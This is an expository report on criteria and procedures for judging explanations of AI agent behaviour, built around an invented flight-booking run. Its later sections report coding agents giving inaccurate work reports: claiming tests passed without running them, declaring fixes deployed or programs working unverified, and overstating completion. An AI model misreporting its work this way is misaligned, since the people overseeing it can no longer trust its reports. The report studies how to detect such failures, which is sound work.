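# Judging explanations of agent behaviour: soundness, accuracy, interpretability and usefulness

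## What an explanation of agent behaviour is, and what the four criteria ask

An explanation of agent behaviour is an account for people of what an AI agent did over many steps and why. An agent pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, choosing each one after observing the results of earlier ones. Most agents today are large language models with tools that let them search websites, open files, run code and make payments. Software that has learned by trial and error to play a game or steer a robot is also an agent.

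Research on explainable AI (XAI) mostly developed around systems simpler than agents. A classifier takes one input x and returns one output y = f(x), and the standard explanation is a set of scores for how strongly each part of x influenced y. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried explanations of this kind on agents. On an ordinary classification task, two popular scoring methods (SHAP and LIME) gave stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two agent benchmarks, the same methods could show which broad traits were associated with success across many runs, but they could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. Checking each run's log against a list of behavioural rules did locate it. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state stood out as 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs. A language model did the checking from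 the logs alone, so any misreadings would affect that figure.

The scores work poorly for agents because they explain only one output. People usually want to understand the whole run, such as why the agent picked a particular tool, dropped a strategy that was working, or carried an early mistake through to the end.

### A run and its log

Chaduvula and colleagues write a run as a sequence of states, actions and observations:

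τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes (such as a tool call) and oₜ is what it observes as a result. The whole sequence is the agent's trajectory.

An invented example makes this concrete. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest refundable flight under £200. The agent's first action, a₀, is a search, and the observation o₀ is a listing of three fares:

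- A, £120, non-refundable
- B, £150, marked refundable
- C, £165, marked refundable

The agent then tries to open B's terms (a₁), and the page fails to load (o₁). It opens C's terms (a₂), which confirm a refund (o₂). It books C (a₃). The states in between hold what the agent carries from one step to the next, such as the request, the fares it has seen and perhaps a plan.

An execution trace is the recorded log of a trajectory. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical contents of such a log as actions, tool calls and their outputs, timestamps, call identifiers and some intermediate states. The contents vary a good deal between agents, and the paper's method has to assume that the log holds enough to reconstruct the behaviour. This assumption can fail because states are harder to record than actions and observations, which cross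 the boundary between the agent and the outside world. A log of the flight run, for example, may well show the error on B's page but not whether that error affected the choice of C.

### Who does the explaining

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) uses "explainer" for an agent that explains its own or another agent's decisions, and "explainee" for the person who receives the explanation. Here, "explainer" is used more broadly for whatever produces the explanation. For agents, there are three main candidates.

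An agent can explain itself. This takes little effort, and it is the explanation most users get when they ask the model that acted why it did something. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns against relying on that answer, since a model can produce a fluent rationale that does not reflect the computation behind its output. Chaduvula and colleagues make the same point about the reasoning that agents write down as they go. In many agent runs, tool results, memory updates or retrieved documents dominate the later decisions, and Chaduvula and colleagues add that the gap between rationale and computation matters most in such cases.

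A second system can read the log and write the explanation, as in the method of Vineis and colleagues. The method splits the user's goal into separate requirements, which for the flight might be "refundable", "under £200" and "cheapest such fare". At each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as settled and whether the log so far contains evidence that it is. Whenever it records a "yes" to either, it must point to a specific place in the log. If the agent treats a requirement as settled without such evidence, the method flags a mismatch. A language model then turns the structured report into prose. The approach works on any agent that keeps a decent log, but the explanation cannot include a cause that left no trace there.

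The last option is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to the agent's behaviour and use it as the explanation. With enough runs of the flight agent, an analyst could train a small decision tree to predict which fare it books, and the tree might amount to "take the cheapest fare whose terms confirm a refund". In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) trained a single decision tree to imitate the hundred trees that a music recommender used. A surrogate describes a pattern across many runs, and it may predict every choice correctly through a different process from the agent's own. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, treat global surrogates as an extreme case because they are trained to match the model's predictions without regard to its internal reasoning.

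An assessor can combine explainers. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play strategy games with hidden information. They collected an agent's stated reasons for each move, its stated beliefs about its opponents, and an outside audit based on the state of the game. They found systematic mismatches between what the agents said, believed and did. Such audits are easier in games, where the environment provides a reference to check against, but the mismatches are still a good reason to check any explainer against independent evidence.

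Here are three accounts of the flight run, invented like the run itself.

- Account 1, the agent's own report: "I read the terms of B and C and booked C, the cheapest refundable fare."
- Account 2: "C's terms confirmed a refund and it cost under £200, so I booked it."
- Account 3: "B was cheaper, but its terms would not load, so I booked C, whose refund I could confirm."

According to Account 1, the agent read B's terms, but that page never loaded. Account 2 doesn't mention B. According to Account 3, the agent passed over a cheaper fare because the page failed to load.

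### Why this rather than that

A printout of everything that led to the booking would not by itself be an explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and complained that AI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions instead.

His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People tend to ask why P happened rather than Q. He calls P the fact and Q the foil, and the person asking often leaves the foil unsaid. For example, "Because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action equally well.

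The flight run has several foils. The agent chose C rather than A because A is non-refundable. An explanation of why it chose C rather than B has to involve the page that would not load. None of the three accounts addresses why it chose C rather than going back to ask the user, and a user who would happily have retried B's page for the sake of £15 might care about that more than anything else.

Explanations are also selected. People don't expect the full causal history of an event. They pick one or two causes from a very long chain, and known biases influence which ones they pick. Explanations are also social, because explainers fit them to what they think the listener already knows. Miller adds that people find a statistical regularity less satisfying than a cause. For example, "It usually books a fare it can verify" is a weak answer without the reason.

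Most of this evidence concerns people explaining everyday events to other people. Applying it to machines is an inference, which Miller supports by citing the argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same sort of explanation from them. The inference seems reasonable, but it complicates grading explanations, because the same run can have several good ones, depending on the foil and the listener.

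Miller also separates explanation from justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision was good and need not describe how it was made. "C was the cheapest fare with a confirmed refund" justifies the booking even if the agent picked C at random.

### The four criteria

An explanation is *sound* if the record supports every claim in it and every inference in it follows. The term comes from logic, where an argument is sound if its form is valid and its premises are true. An assessor of an agent's behaviour can seldom check claims against the world and has to check them against the record, so the claims need only be supported by the record. If the airline's site marks a fare refundable by mistake, an explanation that attributes the marking to the site is sound, whatever the fare's real terms are.

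An explanation is *accurate* if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the behaviour. Suppose the flight agent always books the last fare whose page it opened. An explanation that cites C's price and confirmed refund would be sound, because the log supports both facts, but it would be wrong about why the agent booked C. An explanation can also be accurate but unsound, for example if it gives the real reason but misquotes the fare.

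Accuracy in this sense doesn't depend on whether the agent chose well. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST (IR 8312), distinguishes "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy". If an agent misreads a date and books the wrong day, its decision is bad, but "it misread the date" is an accurate explanation of it. When an explanation looks absurd, the explainer may have got the agent wrong, or the agent may really have reasoned absurdly.

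An explanation has *interpretability* if its intended reader can follow it with reasonable effort. The word also names a research field that studies the internals of models, but here it means a property of an explanation, always relative to a reader. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and family. They also point out that a detailed explanation may reflect the process well but lose its audience, and that shortening it to make it easier to follow may leave out much of the process.

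An explanation is *useful* if the reader performs some stated task better with it than without it. The task could be deciding whether to keep the booking, or finding the fault that made B's page fail. Asking readers whether they found the explanation helpful is not enough to establish this. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding measure users' opinions, not the explanation's practical effectiveness. They still see a place for ratings alongside measures of what people do.

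An explanation can be useful without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the more plausible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer.

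*Completeness* means that an explanation leaves out nothing the reader needs to understand the behaviour. It is relevant to all four criteria. An explanation can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is supported.

All of these are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so deviates from it somewhere. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

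### Other names for the same things

This report separates soundness from accuracy as a working convention, but the literature does not. Many authors use "faithfulness" for one, the other or both. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition of faithfulness as the "accuracy" with which an explanation describes the model's decision process. *Why Not?* (2026), on explanations of automated mission plans, instead requires every claim to be a checkable statement about the planning model and its solution. It lists soundness as one part of faithfulness, along with minimality and completeness. Jacovi and Goldberg found "trustworthy", "descriptive", "transparency", "fidelity" and several other words used for roughly the same idea.

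Kulesza and colleagues are the most likely source of confusion, because they also borrow "soundness" and "completeness" from logic, as two dimensions of what they call fidelity. They define soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth" about the underlying system. An explanation that describes a simpler model than the one the system uses is therefore less sound by their definition, but less accurate by the definitions above.

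The NIST report sets out four principles. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation). The intended recipient should understand this evidence or these reasons (meaningful). They should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process (explanation accuracy). The system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident (knowledge limits). The first principle sets no standard for the quality of the explanation, and the last is more about the system than its explanations.

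Nauta and colleagues offer the longest list, the Co-12. Six properties concern content: correctness, completeness, consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), contrastivity (whether it addresses "why not?" and "what if?") and covariate complexity (whether it uses concepts that people understand). Three concern presentation: compactness, composition and confidence (whether it includes some measure of certainty). The other three concern the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what the user already believes) and controllability (whether the user can influence the explanation). The researchers drew the list from conceptual writing on what makes a good explanation, then used it to sort the evaluation methods in 361 papers from 2014 to 2020, all of which predate today's agents. Of the papers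 that introduced an explanation method, about one in three offered only anecdotal evidence for it, typically a few examples that looked right, and about one in five tested it with users.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the judge sees a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. This may be worse than having no explanation. Plausibility is therefore not one of the four criteria.

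| Source | Term | What the term asks | Nearest criterion here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | soundness | Is the argument valid, with true premises? | soundness |
| Kulesza and colleagues | soundness | Is each part truthful about the underlying system? | accuracy |
| Kulesza and colleagues | completeness | How much of the system does it describe? | completeness, which here covers only what the reader needs |
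| Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | explanation accuracy | Does it reflect the reason for the output, or the process? | accuracy |
| Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | meaningful | Does the intended recipient understand it? | interpretability |
| Nauta and colleagues | correctness | Is it faithful to the model? | accuracy |
| Nauta and colleagues | compactness, composition | Is it short and well organised? | interpretability |
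| Nauta and colleagues | context | Is it relevant to the user's needs? | usefulness, loosely |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | faithfulness | Does it reflect the model's real reasoning? | accuracy |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | plausibility | Does it convince people? | none |

When a paper describes its explanations as faithful, the quickest way to tell which criterion it means is to look at what the researchers compared the explanations with. Vineis and colleagues call their explanations "trace-faithful" and check them against the log, so their claim is about soundness. A claim about accuracy needs evidence of what caused the agent's behaviour, which a log may not contain.

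## Setting up the assessment: the question, the reader and the record

An assessor who reads an explanation before writing down the question can easily end up judging it on whatever question it answers. For example, Account 2 of the flight run mentions only C's refund and price, which reasonably answers "Was C an acceptable fare?" but not "Why not the cheaper one?" Writing the question down first makes this mismatch much easier to spot. It also helps to decide in advance who the explanation is for, how much of the run it has to cover, and what the log must contain for anyone to check it.

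### The question

People want to know much more than why an agent did something. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions they would want the robot to answer. Of these, 21.4% were about details of what the robot had done, 12.6% were about its abilities, 10.7% were about how well the task had gone, and only 9.8% were why-questions. Participants also rated how important it was to get an answer, from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems ("What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?") were rated highest, at 4.01, and why-questions second lowest, at 3.58. However, these participants mostly saw tasks go smoothly, and someone whose money an agent has just spent may well care more about why.

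People's questions also depended on what they had already seen. Questions about execution details made up 36% of those asked about written reports, but 16% of those asked about videos, which already show the details. Users of software agents usually get something closer to the written report, so I expect plain factual questions to be common among them too.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) sorts questions into past, future and hypothetical. Hypothetical questions include "how to be" (what would have to change to get a different outcome?) and "how to still be" (what could change without affecting the outcome?). Each kind needs different evidence, as the flight run illustrates.

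| Kind of question | In the flight run | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Did the agent read B's terms? | every page request and its result |
| Why? | Why did it book C? | the user's request, the fares and terms the agent saw, and any reasons it wrote down before booking |
| Why not, or why this rather than that? | Why C rather than B? | all of that, plus the options it passed over and what happened when it tried them |
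| What next? | Will it rebook if B's page comes back? | its current plan and what it has permission to do |
| What if? | Would it have booked B if the page had loaded? | a way to run the agent again from just before it opened B's page |

The assessor often has to supply the foil, since only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected named an alternative. Small differences in wording matter too. The same researchers point out that "How did you decide how much water to use on the plants?" may only call for a procedure, such as measuring the soil and comparing the result with a target. Similarly, "I opened the refundable fares in order of price" might satisfy someone who asks how the flight agent decided, but not someone who asks why it didn't book B.

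### The reader

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) distinguishes regular users, expert users and people who don't use the system. For agents, it helps to be more specific. A developer may want to know why the flight agent didn't try B's page again. An operator, who runs the agent day to day, may want to know whether other bookings are hitting the same error. An auditor may ask whether the agent had authority to spend £165 without checking first. The traveller just wants to know whether to keep the ticket.

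P7001, a transparency standard from the engineering body IEEE, distinguishes five groups of people: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For end users, it sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (continuous explanation that adapts to the user). Level 3 introduces answers to "why?" and level 4 introduces answers to "what if?". Winikoff and colleagues chose not to divide their scoresheet by group because earlier interviews had found that people move between roles. They recommend identifying the readers, the readers' goals and the acceptable level of risk before filling in the scoresheet. For example, someone who relies on a domestic robot needs less detail about its workings than the agency that certifies it.

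Readers with different levels of experience may also ask different questions. In the robot study, questions about execution details made up 23.3% of those asked by people with little experience of robots and 15.7% of those asked by more experienced people, but the experienced group had only 24 people.

The timing of an explanation also affects what the reader can do with it. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish explanations given before, during and after a task. If the flight agent explains itself before paying, the traveller can tell it to try B again, but after payment the traveller can only decide whether to cancel.

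### The span

An explanation can cover one action, a sub-goal or the whole run. Booking C makes sense on its own, since the agent had confirmed that the fare was refundable. The sub-goal of checking refund terms looks less thorough, because the agent tried B's page once and moved on. Over the whole run, the agent paid £15 more than the lowest fare marked refundable and didn't tell the user, who had asked for the cheapest refundable fare. No single action looks wrong, so an assessor who checks actions one at a time could miss the problem.

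The experiments by Chaduvula and colleagues support taking the whole trajectory as the unit. Their ordinary classification task was to distinguish IT job adverts from others. They altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the explanation still ranked the same words as most influential. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple word-frequency model and 0.61 for a small neural network. This correlation measures how stable the ranking is, so a high value doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

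For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues took 50 airline customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench benchmark. A language model, GPT-5, read the log of each run and marked whether the agent had broken each of six rules (the "rubric"). The rules covered sticking to the user's intent, following a plan, using tools correctly, choosing the right tools, keeping track of the task's state and recovering from errors. GPT-5 did not see whether the run had succeeded. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks. Using SHAP, they found that the marks for intent, state tracking and correct tool use influenced its predictions most.

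The comparison was somewhat unfair to SHAP. Its input was six yes-or-no marks per run, without the log, so it could not identify the step where the run went wrong. The experiment does show that scoring a summary of a run cannot recover what the summary left out.

The finding about state tracking is less reliable. The judge found inconsistent tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Those percentages fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes on the same tasks. Either way, the numbers are small enough that a few errors would matter. If the judge had wrongly flagged two of the failures and wrongly cleared two of the successes, the ratio would drop to about 1.6. State tracking also had the highest ratio of the six rules, and the highest of several noisy figures tends to be an overestimate. The link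 did not reappear on a second benchmark, AssistantBench, where the agent had to find information on the web, but only two of the 33 runs there succeeded, which is too few to detect a link reliably.

Even a solid association would not show that poor state tracking caused the failures. Harder tasks could produce both, and longer runs give an agent more chances to make mistakes. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so an explanation can correctly identify a broken rule without explaining the failure. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that their conclusions are mainly correlational. A direct test would be to correct the agent's state partway through a run and check whether it then succeeds.

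Even without the 2.7 figure, there is a case for examining whole trajectories. If an agent records a date at one step and uses a different one six steps later, nobody can see the inconsistency by looking at either step alone. The explanation can still cover less than the record. A developer fixing the page error may only need an account of one action, but the assessor should have the whole log.

### The record

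Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and sorted what agent logs contain into five types of information:

- context, such as which agent acted and in what state
- inputs and results, such as the arguments of a tool call and what came back
- metadata, such as times and costs
- reasoning that the agent expressed, such as plans
- permissions

Logging systems record the last two less consistently, even though why-questions depend heavily on reasoning and an auditor may care most about permissions. Logs also often have gaps at handovers between agents. If the flight agent passed the payment to a second agent, the two agents' separate logs might not show what the first told the second.

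The survey also warns that detailed logs may not be sufficient evidence. When a log lacks reasoning, some tools reconstruct it from the agent's inputs and outputs. This reconstruction is another system's inference, and an assessor should label it as one because it may look like part of the record.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. It advises developers to record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A record of rejected plans would be very helpful for answering "why not?" questions. The influence of retrieved information, such as the error on B's page, is harder to log, and an agent's own statement that the error mattered would not establish that it did.

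The assessor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which seems too short a delay to justify leaving these steps out. Its experiments also recovered some of the information about who was responsible when conventional logs were missing, which is useful after an accident but not something to rely on when planning an assessment.

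Chaduvula and colleagues propose a three-part "minimal explanation packet" that combines each explanation with the means of checking it. The first part is the explanation. The second is the evidence and context, which for an airline agent includes the user's request, the observations at each step, the tool calls and their results, and changes to the agent's plan or memory. The third is a set of verification signals, such as rubric marks or the results of running the agent again. A packet for Account 3 would contain the account, the log entries for both fare pages, and a comparison of runs in which B's page loads with runs in which it fails to load.

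They judge explanations on four criteria of their own. Scope is whether the explanation covers a single step or the whole trajectory. Grounding, which is close to soundness, is whether it links to observable evidence. Reliability, which is close to accuracy, is whether there is evidence that it reflects how the system actually behaved. Auditability is whether it supports debugging, replay and oversight.

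One of their suggested signals of reliability is how often failed and successful runs break each rule. I don't think this works for an individual explanation, because it describes a set of runs and doesn't show whether the explanation of any one run is right. The four criteria also leave out whether the reader can follow the explanation or use it to do anything better.

### The scoresheet

A packet covers a single explanation, while Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet covers the system that produces the explanations. The scoresheet can be used to assess an existing system or to specify what a new one must offer.

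| Part | Items | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | source code; access to developers; access to trusted domain experts | tick each that applies |
| | training data available | yes, no, not applicable |
| Veracity | how reliable explanations are | low, high, not applicable |
| | steps taken to ensure reliability | free text |
| Global explanations | how the system works; how well it works | tick each |
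| Local explanations (of particular behaviour) | customised to the person; interactive; give confidence; say how far they generalise | tick each |
| Concepts used | examples, features, beliefs, events or percepts, goals, actions, preferences, values, other | tick each |
| Question types | past: did, why, why not, contrastive; future: will, why, why not, contrastive; hypothetical: what if, how to be, how to still be | tick each |
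| Generating explanations from questions | fully automated, partially automated, manual | tick |

There are no points and no total. A separate checklist supports the two global items. For example, "how well it works" should cover performance, risks and limitations.

Veracity is the hardest part to fill in. The assessor can ask the developers how the system generates its explanations, or look for two situations in which the agent behaves differently but the explanation cites only things that are the same in both. Suppose the flight agent books B when B's page loads and C when it doesn't. Account 2 cites only C's refund and price, which are the same in both cases, so it omits the page failure that led the agent to book C.

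Winikoff and colleagues tried the scoresheet on six systems. For one of them, ChatGPT, they asked for a three-day itinerary for Wellington, New Zealand, then questioned its choices. Asked why it had recommended a nearby wine region, ChatGPT cited the short drive, the scenery and the wine, among other things. Asked why it had not recommended a particular café, it praised the café's gelato and location and offered to add it, but gave no reason in the transcript for leaving it out. The researchers had expected ChatGPT to do relatively poorly, but concluded that it did quite well at providing explanations. However, they found no information on any steps to make the explanations match its actual reasons, so they judged that users could not rely on them. A total score could have obscured this problem because it would also have counted the ticks for question types. The café answer also suggests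 reading the replies before ticking "why not?".

By contrast, they judged explanations of a service robot reliable because its planner logs what it did and why, although developers have to assemble the explanations by hand. This judgement may not extend to language-model agents, because a planner's log can contain the factors that determined its choice, whereas a language model's log may contain only its actions and what it wrote about them. Only the scoresheet's creators have used it so far, so nobody knows whether two independent assessors would fill it in the same way.

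### A specification for the flight run

For the traveller, the assessor might write the following before opening any of the three accounts:

- Question: why did the agent book C at £165 rather than B, which the listing marked as refundable at £150?
- Reader: the traveller, who has no technical background and must decide whether to keep C or cancel it and try for B.
- Span: the whole run, from the request to the booking.
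- Record: the exact request, the listing as the agent received it, every attempt to open a fare page with its time and result, the booking call, any plan or reasons the agent wrote before booking, and whether it had permission to pay without asking. The log should be the original, with protection against later edits.
- Replay: a way to run the agent again from just before it opened B's page, with the page loading in some runs and failing in others.
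- Limits: the log can establish that B's page failed, but not that this was why the agent passed over B.

A developer investigating the same booking would need a different specification. The question might be why the agent tried B's page only once, and the explanation could stop when the agent moved on to C. The record would also need to include the full error message and the agent's instructions for handling failed pages.

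## Checking soundness: each claim against the record

Once the assessor has fixed the question and secured the log, checking soundness takes four steps:

1. Split the explanation into single claims.
2. Find the log entry that bears on each claim.
3. Mark the claim as supported if the log establishes it, contradicted if the log shows otherwise, or unsupported if the log leaves it open.
4. Check that every inference follows from the claims it rests on.

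Checking each claim against the record does not require knowing how the agent works, so the same check applies whether the agent, a second model or a surrogate produced the explanation.

### Splitting the explanation

The approach comes from fact-checking text that language models write. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into "atomic facts", each holding one piece of information, and computes the share that a chosen source supports:

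score = supported facts ÷ all facts in the text

Assessors check an agent's explanation against the log, and small claims are easier to mark. Account 1 of the flight run includes "I read the terms of B and C", which is true of C but not of B. An assessor who finds the log entry for C's page might pass the whole clause. If the assessor splits the clause in two, the claim about C passes and the claim about B fails.

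Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims drawn from them, in which eleven segments had problems. In five the split slightly changed the meaning, in three it was incomplete, and in two it left a word such as "it" without a referent. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by only 0.07 on average.

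When splitting explanations, a bigger risk is losing the connecting words. Account 3 splits into four facts about fares and pages, but the word "so" makes them an explanation. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite each sentence to stand alone and identify the relationships in it before splitting it. An assessor working by hand can get the same benefit by keeping two lists, one of claims and one of inferences.

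### Finding the evidence

Each claim needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims and had a language model judge the rumours. Splitting helped when each smaller claim came with the passage relevant to it. When every claim came with the same full set of evidence, splitting didn't help and often made the judgements worse. The study used news rumours rather than agent logs, but the finding probably applies to logs too, so an assessor should cite the specific log entry for each claim instead of writing "see log".

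The entry also has to concern the same thing, at the same time, as the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy". The health check had run, but on an older version of the software. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both test cases, although it had never run the final version. In the flight run, the listing supports a claim about C's price at the time of the search. If the price changed before payment, the listing would not support a claim about what the traveller paid.

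Claims about outcomes need different evidence from claims about actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, extracted 20,641 claims from coding agents' final messages. About 63% were about actions, 32% were about outcomes and 5% were about things the agent had not done. An action claim needs a log entry for the action, while an outcome claim needs an entry for whatever verified the outcome, which was often missing. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files, not run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log held no push command. "I booked C" needs both the booking call and the site's confirmation, since the call alone only shows an attempt. A claim that the agent did *not* do something is harder still to check, because it depends on the log being complete.

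### Marking the claims

The three marks correspond closely to the labels that Akhter and colleagues gave their annotators: true, false and unverified. On 300 claims that more than one person labelled, chance-corrected agreement was 0.81 (1 would be perfect), so people can apply such labels fairly consistently. When Akhter and colleagues fed imperfect labels into the final judgement, withheld verdicts did much less harm than wrong ones. So an assessor who can't decide should mark the claim as unsupported and say why.

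Assessors also need to decide how far they can use ordinary knowledge to fill gaps in a log. One report in the study by Yang and colleagues said that an installation command had created a particular file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command had succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but an automated checker rejected it. Either rule is defensible, but the assessor should pick one before starting and apply it to every explanation.

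Applied to the three accounts of the flight run, with a log that includes the booking confirmation, the procedure gives:

| Account | Claim | Evidence in the log | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent read B's terms | B's page failed to load | contradicted |
| 1 | The agent read C's terms | C's page loaded | supported |
| 1 | The agent booked C | booking call and confirmation | supported |
| 1 | C was the cheapest refundable fare | the listing marks B refundable at £150; B's terms never loaded | unsupported |
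| 2 | C's terms confirmed a refund | C's terms page | supported |
| 2 | C cost under £200 | the listing: £165 | supported |
| 2 | The agent booked C | booking call and confirmation | supported |
| 3 | B was cheaper than C | the listing: £150 against £165 | supported |
| 3 | B's terms would not load | B's page failed to load | supported |
| 3 | The agent booked C | booking call and confirmation | supported |
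| 3 | The agent could confirm C's refund | C's terms page | supported |

Account 1 has 2 of 4 claims supported, Account 2 has 3 of 3 and Account 3 has 4 of 4.

The last claim of Account 1 is the only difficult one. The listing marks a cheaper fare as refundable, which counts against the claim, but the terms might have shown that it wasn't, and the agent never saw them. If the account had called C "the cheapest fare marked refundable", the log would be enough to show that the claim was false.

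These fractions are easy to misread. *OpenFActScore* (2025) sets out three assumptions behind this kind of score: nobody could dispute whether a fact is supported, every fact matters equally, and the source never conflicts with itself. All three can fail for an agent's log. The last claim of Account 1 is open to dispute. "I booked C" tells the traveller nothing new, while "I read B's terms" could persuade them to stop looking at B. If B's terms page had loaded, it might have conflicted with the listing. Padding also raises the score. With ten more trivial but true claims, Account 1's score would rise from 2 of 4 to 12 of 14, or 86%, even though the account would still contain the same false statement. An assessor should therefore list every failed claim alongside the fraction.

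Published rates need the same care, because researchers use different criteria. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or it goes beyond what the record establishes, and they set aside claims they can't settle from the record. *AgentSWE* counts a report as unsupported only if the record contradicts it.

### Checking the inferences

To check an inference, the assessor takes the supported claims as given, adds any premise the explanation leaves unstated, and asks whether the conclusion follows. Account 3 moves from "B's terms would not load" and "C's refund was confirmed" to booking C. This inference passes because the premise it needs, that the agent should only book a fare whose refund it has confirmed, is a reasonable reading of the traveller's request. Account 2's inference also passes, because the two facts it cites show that C meets two parts of the request,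 which is a reason to book it. Those facts would not establish that C was the cheapest option, but Account 2 doesn't claim that it was.

Suppose a fourth account said "B's terms would not load, so B was not refundable". Its premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

Such mistakes are common in practice. Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that developers had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent tested whether a plugin would start by using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to connect to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The researchers suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result and said that startup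 in the real program was still unchecked. Their sample leans towards errors that users notice, so the 69.3% may not hold for unfaithful claims in general.

In 25 of the 339 claims, the agent stated a cause as fact when its observations had not isolated it. For example, an agent investigating silent audio playback blamed one component in a chain of several. Bypassing much of the chain later restored the sound, but this didn't show which component had been at fault. An assessor should mark a claim like this as unsupported, however plausible the diagnosis.

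The word "so" in Accounts 2 and 3 also implies a causal claim about why the agent acted. The assessor can't settle this claim from the log and should leave it for the test of accuracy.

### How often reports fail, and whether a model can check them

Yang and colleagues also sampled 435 work reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.24%). They left out claims they could not confirm or refute from the record, so the true share could be higher. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, whose contributors are mostly early adopters.

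Claims of completion deserve the closest look. In *AgentSWE*, nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine described the work as complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection to examine whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced plans, logs and reports to sequences of six action types, such as reading and writing. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because if every planned step appears in the log in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The finding still gives an assessor reason to check the report for planned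 steps that the agent didn't carry out. Account 1 would fit this pattern if the flight agent had planned to read both sets of terms.

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model, with widely varying results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. They then coded 99 of its decisions by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, while they marked 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. In most of the disagreements, the model's verdict was more favourable to the agent, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

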